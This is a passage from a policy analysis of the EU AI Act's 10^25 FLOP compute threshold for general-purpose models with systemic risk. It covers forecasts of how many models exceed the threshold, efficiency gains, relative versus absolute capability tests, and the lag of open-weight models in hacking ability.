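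Some secondary reports in spring 2026 gave very different counts. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), the total rose from 12 on 20 April to more than 30 in under two weeks. The rise can't have been real, because Epoch had already named 33 models a year earlier. The same article put the growth of frontier training compute at about 44-fold a year, but Epoch's own figure is about fivefold, so the article may have dropped a decimal point. A model's training compute never falls, so 33 is best treated as a minimum for late 2026.

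Probably none of the language models on that list is still among the most advanced. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025, a few months after the list, and has since risen to 41.3%. The list goes back to GPT-4, released in March 2023, and includes a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco that was trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. All the models on the list except the borderline cases would still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if their providers offered them in the EU.

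These models fell behind because the leaders kept using more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. According to Epoch's current list, the largest model when negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the threshold. The largest training run Epoch knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold.

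Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so the gap is probably wider now. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, one finished in November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 400 times the threshold. This figure is an extrapolation from that growth rate.

Smaller developers are also reaching the threshold more easily. Epoch estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the chip cost of 10^25 FLOP falls by about a third each year.

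Growth in frontier training compute may slow. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. The largest runs would grow tenfold in 22 months instead of 17, so a fixed threshold would still fall behind quickly.

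### What the forecasts predicted

Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their interval spans 25 to 2,007 models. Some of that range reflects growth over the year, but most of it is uncertainty. A regulator could check 25 models individually, but not 2,000.

The count for mid-2025 was close to the bottom of the interval. Epoch's list had 33 models, or 55 if every uncertain case was over the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, which also suggests a total well below the upper end. However, neither figure would include models that developers keep secret, and the count would be higher if each heavily modified version were treated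 as a separate model.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It estimates how much computing power will be available for AI and how much of that developers will use for training, then divides the training share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

The lower end of that range looks easy to reach. Developers added the first 33 models in a little over two years, or about 15 a year. From mid-2025, they would have to add 20 a year to reach the lower end and 78 a year to reach 306. The mid-2025 count is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because the forecast depends on how sharply the pace increases after 2025.

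Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast for 10^26 FLOP, the new threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum as it has been in the past. Its scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many models they release and how many of those models use nearly as much compute as the largest run.

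| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These figures cover only models that Epoch considers notable, for example because many people use or cite them. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. At least one important assumption has held up so far, since the median scenario has training compute growing 4.6-fold a year and Epoch reported fivefold growth in November 2026.

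Every forecast for a fixed threshold shows more new models exceeding it each year. Even if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, about 30 models would exceed it at the start of 2027 in the median scenario, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine. At current growth rates, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets about 17 months of growth in the largest training runs.

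### How less compute can reach the frontier

The presumption can miss a strong model because it is based on the number of training operations, which doesn't measure what the model learned from them. Developers can get more capability from each operation in several ways, some of which add capability that the count leaves out.

Algorithmic efficiency is the broadest of these. With cleaner training data, a model can learn as much from fewer tokens. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the number of active parameters. Both lower the result of the 6 × N × D formula without necessarily making the model worse.

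A test by Epoch AI gives a sense of how large the effect is. When developers don't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch sometimes estimates it from benchmark results. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. The method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which had actually used 7.9 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V2 performed like a model with 4.6 times its compute, while Llama 3.1 405B performed like one with about two thirds of its compute.

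Epoch's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With errors of that size, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP can easily be as capable as one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, though the presumption applies only to the second. A model is less likely to match one trained with five times as much compute, but the 90% interval for Epoch's errors includes a factor of five.

Erben and colleagues warn that nobody has good measurements of efficiency at the frontier. A proper experiment would repeat a huge training run with one technique removed, which costs too much for most researchers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities could fund such studies. They add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so regulators cannot use past trends to predict when a small model will catch up.

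Distillation lets one developer benefit from compute that another has already used. Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of worked solutions, which it generated privately with a model that has 400 billion active parameters. Training takes 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the solutions takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, both count towards the total but the compute used to train the larger model does not, so the total is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold.

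Reinforcement learning after pre-training also weakens the link between training compute and capability. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as programming exercises, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. This compute counts toward the threshold, but it can improve reasoning far more than the same amount of extra pre-training would. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example. If DeepSeek used a fifth of R1's total compute for the later stages, as Erben and colleagues report, the total was only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Yet R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1-preview in Krakauer's comparison of published results.

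According to Erben and colleagues, compute thresholds would stop working if developers mostly reused existing models and improved them with later training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, because the largest training runs were still growing. That growth is good evidence that leading developers still want more compute, but it does not show that a developer with less compute will stay behind.

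The count excludes the compute a model uses to reason when it answers, because only training compute counts. Each token the model writes takes about two operations per active parameter. With 37 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations, and an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes forty times as many.

Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models, because scores may relate to compute differently in those models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index supports this caution. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of about 9 points before reasoning models and about 20 points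 since. Later training and thinking time are the most likely reasons, although better data may also have contributed.

### Compute and scores side by side

The benchmark trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues gives combined scores for 33 models, which allows a direct comparison of compute with capability. For several of those models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B, developers published enough information to calculate the compute.

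DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, and Alibaba reported 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.27 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The table adds Llama 3.1 405B and two OpenAI models whose compute is less certain.

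| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Combined score | Place out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | Epoch's judgement from its small size | 3.11 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens | 1.83 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens | 1.11 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | About 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch's estimate from benchmark scores | 0.99 | 9 |
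| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens | 0.52 | 13 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are both below the 10^25 FLOP threshold but score higher than GPT-4o, whose score the trial uses as an illustrative cut-off for high-impact capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored below the cut-off. Any compute threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 would therefore also include Llama 3.1 405B.

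The comparison with GPT-4o is weaker than it looks because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. Epoch inferred the figure from benchmark results, so using it as evidence of how compute relates to benchmark results is circular. The estimate could also be too high by a factor of five, which would put GPT-4o below the threshold. The comparison with Llama avoids this problem because it uses published inputs.

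About 85% of DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama in the combined score comes from two tests, the science questions of GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. On MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, it leads by only three percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B trails Llama slightly on general knowledge and programming and overtakes it only because of science and mathematics, so its place above Llama depends on how much weight an evaluator gives to mathematics. This pattern would make sense if large training runs mainly add knowledge, while careful data selection and later training improve problem-solving. However, four tests and three models are too few to establish that, and some of the trial's runs were faulty.

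Qwen is also close enough to the threshold that the accounting rules could affect whether it crosses. Another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP spent on fine-tuning or generating private synthetic data would put it over. DeepSeek-V3 is much further below the threshold and would need about three times its calculated compute to reach it. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 chips, an eighth as many as Meta used for Llama.

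This does not prove that DeepSeek-V3 had high-impact capabilities, because it would qualify with GPT-4o as the reference model but not with o1-preview. The best example of a frontier model below the threshold is o3-mini, which scored highest of the 33 models in the trial. Epoch considers it likely that OpenAI trained o3-mini, o1-mini and o4-mini with less than 10^25 FLOP, because they are small. If so, the presumption did not apply to o3-mini. OpenAI could confirm or refute this.

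### Signs of the same pattern in 2026

The leading models of 2026 are harder to compare because developers have disclosed so little about how they trained them. The closest match is from April 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index and GPT-5.5 led with 60. In 2025, Moonshot had reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for the original Kimi K2, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

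If K2.6 kept the same number of active parameters, Moonshot could have trained it on about 52 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as in the original training, before crossing 10^25 FLOP. K2.6, which came within 10% of the leader, was therefore probably below the threshold, although the compute Moonshot used for reinforcement learning could change that.

Llama 3.1 405B could serve as the weaker model above the threshold, but it dates from 2024. A pair from 2026 would need a new model that scores lower than K2.6 and has published training compute above 10^25 FLOP. Many new models surely exceed the threshold and still score lower, since even a mediocre developer can now reach it easily, but developers have little reason to disclose an inefficient training run.

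Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch gives no compute figure for GLM-5.3 there, so the result doesn't show how much compute it took to catch up. Still, a delay of half a year leaves a regulator little time to notice that an ability once limited to the best closed models has spread to models it was not watching.

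### A threshold that follows the largest training run

The Commission could replace the fixed threshold with a fraction of the largest known training run, so that the threshold rises as the largest run grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* measures how far the threshold is below the largest run in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. The table combines the paper's estimates with a threshold calculated from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

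| Distance below the largest run | Threshold with Grok 4 as the largest | Median number of models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | About 7 |
| 1 order of magnitude | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | About 15 |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 21–22 |

In the forecast, these yearly numbers stay roughly stable, while the number of models above a fixed threshold grows at an increasing rate. A threshold at one tenth of the largest run would also cover about as many models as Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine.

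The stability is less certain than it looks in the table. The forecast has wide 90% intervals, and Epoch's figures are lower. In a typical year since 2010, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest one. Epoch's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, with 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. Part of the difference comes from Epoch's narrower definition of which models count. The rest depends on whether a few companies use far more compute than everyone else or many use similar amounts.

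A relative threshold also requires someone to know how much compute the largest training run used. The public record may be more than a year behind, but the Commission can get more current figures because providers must include their estimated compute when they notify it. The Commission would still miss a model that a developer never offers in Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall growth trend instead of a single run, so that one exceptional model or one false report would not move the threshold too far.

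They also worry that a moving threshold would make planning harder for developers. This seems manageable, because the threshold would normally only rise. A developer that planned to stay below it would still do so, and one that expected to exceed it might end up below it. For a six-monthly review, Erben and colleagues propose setting each threshold with a doubling of training compute in mind and publishing a likely range for later periods. Developers could then see roughly where the threshold would be when a training run of two to six months ended.

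The more serious weakness is that a relative threshold still measures compute. The largest model on Epoch's mid-2025 list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of one tenth of that would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure reach that level, and one of them is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was a year and a half old by then. DeepSeek-V3 would have been even further below the threshold than it is under the current 10^25 rule. A relative threshold removes many outdated models from the upper tier, but it is worse at catching strong models trained with little compute.

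### Who wants a different number

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51(3) gives two examples of why a change might be needed, algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. If better algorithms let a model reach a given level of capability with less compute, the threshold has to fall to keep covering that level. But it has to rise to keep the number of covered developers small if better hardware puts 10^25 FLOP within reach of more of them.

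Erben and colleagues favour raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Their main reason is that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also argue that a low threshold could discourage smaller developers and research institutions from putting models on the European market. For strong models below the new threshold, they would rely on the Commission's power to classify them individually.

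France and Germany also want a higher threshold, but for a more commercial reason. They hoped to ease the regulatory burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French company Mistral has an obvious interest in this. Epoch estimates that training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, so raising the threshold tenfold would remove the presumption for both.

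Bertuzzi also reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut it. The Act already allows a rebuttal, so the second proposal is probably a call for a procedure that works in practice. Bengio's support shows that companies seeking lighter rules are not the only ones who want revision. People mainly concerned about safety may also want a small upper tier, because regulators who have to supervise hundreds of ordinary models have less time for the few dangerous ones.

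Others have wanted a lower threshold, such as the 10^24 FLOP that Hacker proposed in 2023. That threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, but also many models that are clearly not advanced. As of May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, though it does not say how many exceeded 10^24. Google's objections to compute as a measure of capability apply to any compute threshold.

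The best argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that developers notify the Commission about models above it, but the Commission reads the notification rules as not requiring them to report frontier models below it. If the threshold were raised, the Commission might not know about some of the models that developers now report.

When Erben and colleagues proposed raising the threshold, there was a considerable risk that 10^26 FLOP would miss leading models. Of the models Epoch had estimates for in mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. The Opus 4 estimate was speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 might therefore have missed Opus 4, which the experts who drafted the code of practice had named as an example of the kind of model they had in mind. The leading models of late 2026 are more likely to exceed 10^26, so the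 case for raising the threshold is stronger now.

Another reason for caution is that a company deciding whether to begin a large training run needs to know which duties will apply when it ends. Bertuzzi describes the dispute as a test of how adaptable rules can coexist with legal predictability. But a published schedule of increases, like a permanent number, would tell developers what to expect, and it would be more useful to them than a figure the Commission might change at any time.

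The Commission has moved slowly on updating the threshold. It planned to brief EU countries on its approach in September 2025, and the internal note from early 2026 that LexisNexis summarised listed a review among its priorities. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The legislators could have changed the number themselves in the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's research service, they instead used it to address problems such as missing standards and setting up national authorities.

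## Should the test follow the frontier or a fixed level of danger?

Whether the Commission should raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold depends on whether the upper tier is meant to give early warning or to cover every model at a given level of capability. Erben and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers. A relative test compares a model with the best models of its time, so it picks out new leaders. An absolute test covers every model above a fixed level of capability or danger.

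Article 3(64) sets a relative test. Heim and Koessler read it as referring to a moving set of models, because legislators who meant the frontier on a particular date would have specified the date for legal certainty. Their reading of the current law leaves open whether a relative test is a good idea.

### The case for following the frontier

The argument for a relative test runs as follows:

1. New risks appear first in the most capable models.
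2. Nobody can list those risks in advance.
3. Regulators can examine only a few models thoroughly.
4. Scrutiny should therefore follow the frontier.

A simple model from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supports the claim that new risks appear first at the frontier:

performance = A(H(spending))

H determines how many training operations a given budget buys, and A determines how much performance those operations yield. Both improve over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again and reach each new ability first (the performance effect). The access effect can be very fast. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5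 in 2021.

Experience in 2026 fits this model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two closed models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

The claim has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, but such specialised models are outside Chapter V under either test. A more serious problem, which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, is that a developer may not notice a dangerous ability until many people are using the model. Even if the claim is entirely true, it only concerns where risks appear first, which is a reason to bring new leaders into the upper tier but not to let older models out.

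Experts can name some of the risks in advance. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues listed automated cyberattacks, bioweapon design, targeted disinformation and the evasion of human control, and the code of practice specified almost the same four risks two years later. Specific abilities are still hard to predict, because they can emerge abruptly while general performance improves smoothly, and experts cannot say in advance at what level each one becomes dangerous. Heim and Koessler note that the first paper on testing for dangerous capabilities appeared only about a year before their own 2024 study, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability.

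Regulators can examine only a limited number of models, but the upper tier can still be large because the duties fall on providers. The Commission could include many models and check only some, as tax authorities audit a sample of returns. The counterargument is that duties nobody checks mainly burden honest companies. In their statement on the European Commission's code of practice, the chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. A test that follows the frontier is of little use unless someone monitors developments there. The chairs warned that nobody at the AI Office had that job, and recommended a foresight unit.

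Heim and Koessler offer a better reason for a relative test. They argue that regulators impose duties on the newest models because these might be dangerous, not because anyone knows that they are. Uncertainty is greatest for new models and shrinks as people study them. If study shows that a model is safe, it makes sense to end its provider's extra duties. But study may also show that the model is dangerous, and under a purely relative test it would still leave the upper tier once enough competitors overtook it.

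### The case for a fixed level of danger

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. The harm a model can do depends on its abilities, not its rank.
2. An ability that was dangerous when new stays dangerous when it is common.
3. A model should therefore not leave the upper tier merely because others overtook it.

Biology is the clearest example of a model's danger not depending on its rank, since a pathogen does not become less deadly when a better model appears. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Rank matters more in computer security, where a defender with a better model may find and fix a flaw before an attacker with a weaker model can exploit it. But this helps only the organisations that have the better model and use it in time.

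An ability can become more dangerous as it spreads to open-weight models, because nobody controls access to them and users can easily bypass their safeguards, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes.

The usual reply is that society's defences improve too, so an ability that was dangerous yesterday may be manageable today. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then issued security fixes at record rates. But it also quotes a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who believes that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Fixes can also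 help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article responds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

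Better defences, such as updated software in hospitals, are a good reason to raise the level at which an ability counts as dangerous. A competitor's release of a stronger model doesn't show that defences have improved, so it is not a reason to drop the older model from the classification.

Supporters of a relative test also point out that dangerous abilities appear first in frontier models, so regulators may have had months to study an ability and prepare for its spread by the time cheaper models acquire it. They add that other laws cover common tools. Hacking, for example, is a crime whatever software the attacker uses. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and on orders for synthetic DNA. Erben and colleagues prefer such measures to a lower compute threshold, which they would use only as a last resort.

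These replies are fairly convincing for models already on the market, where more paperwork would achieve little. They are weaker for a new open-weight model that matches last year's leading models. Criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done, and no authority can recall every downloaded copy. The upper-tier duties could require the provider to look for the danger before release, but a relative test exempts the provider because the model is behind the frontier. A voluntary US framework has a similar gap. It provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it has not covered open ones so far.

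### How quickly abilities spread

How much this gap matters depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. Researchers measure the lag by finding when the best closed models reached the level of today's best open ones. In the table, the June 2026 estimate comes from AISI and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Ability | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
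| General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so the lag in hacking had narrowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the lag in general capability had widened slightly, so there is no clear overall trend.

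The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the benchmarks are public or private. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The longer lag is probably closer to the truth, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

A model can also be only a short time behind the frontier yet much less capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, which had just made their largest jump in capability.

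Even on the shortest estimate, a strict relative test may stop covering a level of ability before open-weight models reach it. With a 10% margin, GPT-6 Astra would have dropped out of the leading group in less than eleven weeks. If that pace is typical, the developers who make the ability available to everyone never face the extra duties on that ground. Models that run on ordinary computers reach the same level soon afterwards. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

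### Attacks with cheap models in 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use programs that security teams originally built to test their own defences, and run them on "cheap, capable open models" or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The programs work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

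The report supports the view that harm does not depend on rank, because attackers evidently did not need the best model. But it also reveals a problem with a simple absolute test. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. The increase came from speed, scale and low cost. A danger level defined as "can do what only expert hackers can do" would therefore miss some of the models involved. The NCSC added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, which supports those who would rely on defences and other laws. It did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so nobody can tell how many attacks stricter rules for open models might have affected.

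The frontier provided an early warning. The two closed models made their jump in April, and the intelligence agencies issued their warning in June. In late September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. About five months passed between the jump and the period in which the NCSC later saw the increase. This sequence shows that a warning is not enough if organisations neglect basic security, but it does not prove that better models caused the attacks, since the attack programs may matter more.

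On 1 December, the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, they will reach this level between April and July 2027.

### A three-year pause and a sudden leap

Suppose the leading developers stop training stronger models for three years, while research and chip-making continue. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. If the same rates applied to language models, the compute needed to match the frontier would fall by a factor of 2^4 = 16 in three years, and the price of each operation by a factor of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8. The total cost would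 fall by a factor of about 45, so a model that cost $100 million to train, the highest figure reported for GPT-4, would cost about $2.2 million to match.

If the frontier stood still, a relative test would cover more and more models, because developers would keep catching up and no model would be overtaken. An absolute test would cover the same newcomers if the leading models were already dangerous, and no models if they were not. If the leading models are harmless, three years of study should reveal it, and the relative test would burden many companies needlessly. If they are dangerous, broad coverage is right, since Pilz and colleagues warn that a long pause lets more and more developers build dangerous models. But the relative test produces the right result here only because the still frontier makes "as good as the best" a fixed level.

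The compute presumption would miss many of the newcomers, because a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold.

Suppose instead that the best models all score about 40 out of 100 on some index and a new one scores 80. With a 10% margin, the cut-off rises from 36 to 72, and only the new model meets the relative test. But the older models are less dangerous than before only if defenders can use the new one against attacks that rely on the older ones.

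An absolute test would still cover the models that used to be the most advanced if they were above the danger level. It would also cover the new model, unless its only dangerous ability was one that nobody had thought to list. A relative test would cover the new model even then, because it does not depend on a list.

| Test | Covered after the pause | Covered after the leap |
|---|---|---|
| Relative, within 10% of the best | The old leaders and every model that has caught up | The new model alone |
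| Absolute, old leaders above the danger level | The same models, plus weaker ones above the level | The new model, the old leaders and any others above the level |
| Absolute, old leaders below the danger level | No model | The new model, if it reaches the level |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Every model above the number, but not those that caught up with less | Every model above the number, however far behind |

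### What happens while the number stays at 10^25

A fixed compute threshold works like a crude absolute test, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays above it however many other models overtake it. The test is crude because it fixes the amount of computation rather than the resulting capability. Better training methods make models at the threshold more capable, though capability there rises more slowly than at the frontier.

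The 10^25 FLOP threshold is now three years old. The table shows how high it would have to be today to achieve different aims. It assumes that the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year and again uses the rate of improvement from image recognition, so the first figure is only illustrative.

| Aim | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cover the same level of capability as in December 2023 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP |
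| Keep the number | 10^25 FLOP |
| Stay equally far below the largest training run | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

A test based on a fixed level of danger and a test that follows the frontier would now need thresholds that differ by a factor of about 2,000, and the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP is right for neither.

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP has nevertheless changed what the law covers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and concluded that the Act regulated models at and above the frontier. They described a threshold below the frontier as a very cautious alternative, with a large margin of safety but the greatest risk of burdening harmless models. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so the frontier is now above their range. Without a vote, the Act has moved to the more cautious approach.

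People who favour an absolute test may welcome this result, but they should not rely on it, because the compute threshold misses efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 and a provider can still rebut the presumption by showing that its model trails the frontier. If the legislators want to cover dangerous models that no longer lead the field, a rule that names the dangers would work better than an outdated threshold.

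### Combining the two tests

One such rule is a relative test with an absolute floor. Let F be the score a model needs to match the frontier and D the score at which it becomes dangerous. A model belongs to the upper tier if it reaches either one:

capability ≥ min(F, D)

With a 10% margin, F was 58.5 on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026. If D were 40, the rule would cover fourteen models, compared with five under the relative test alone. If a new model then scored much higher, F would rise, but the rule would still cover those fourteen. If D were above the frontier, the rule would still cover the leading models, whose dangers nobody fully understands yet.

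A legislator could instead require a model to reach both F and D, which replaces "min" with "max". This would exempt harmless models at the frontier, but it would still exempt a dangerous model as soon as others overtook it, so it gives up the main benefit of a floor.

In practice, D would have to be a separate level for each listed ability, such as hacking or help with pathogens, because a score on a general index does not measure danger. The levels would also need regular review. Heim and Koessler list the relevant considerations, including the balance between attack and defence, the number and skill of malicious actors, and society's ability to cope with failures. Better software security could justify a higher level for hacking within a few years, while the level for pathogens might have to stay the same for much longer.

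The main drawback of the either-or rule is that the upper tier grows as abilities spread. Setting different duties for different models would limit this growth's burden. Providers at the frontier would search broadly for unknown dangers, while those further behind would test only for listed dangers, ideally before publishing a model's parameters. The code of practice drawn up on the European Commission's behalf already allows some variation, since it makes the depth of an assessment proportionate to the risk and lets providers reuse assessments that are still appropriate.

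An automatic floor would require an amendment to the Act, but the Commission could approximate one by designating individual models. Recital 111 allows this for a model with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", which is a fixed standard. However, Article 51(1)(b) refers to high-impact capabilities, which are relative, and a recital cannot override an article. The Commission would therefore be on firmer ground if it relied on equivalent impact rather than equivalent capabilities. It could argue that an open-weight model with the hacking skills of last spring's best closed models can do as much harm as a stronger model behind a monitored service. To have an effect before the weights are public, the Commission would have to start work when a closed model first shows the ability, which on current estimates would give it about six months.

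## Wide use without frontier capability

A model of ordinary ability can affect many people because they all use it. An assistant built into popular office software may be useless to a hacker, but if it describes male and female employees differently in performance reviews, it does so in every company that bought the software. The capability test in Article 51(1)(a) does not measure how widely a model is used. Such a model can enter the upper tier only if the Commission designates it under Article 51(1)(b).

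### What "an impact equivalent" means

Article 51(1)(b) covers models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out" in point (a). The European Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. The provisional agreement between the European Parliament and the Council already paired capabilities with impact.

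The phrase is odd because point (a) sets out capabilities but no impact. Read literally, it would require the Commission to compare one model's impact with another's capabilities. The most sensible reading is that the model's impact must be as great as that expected under the Act from a model with high-impact capabilities, but the Act does not specify how great that is. The comparison with "the set threshold" in Recital 111 does little to clarify this, since the threshold is an amount of compute.

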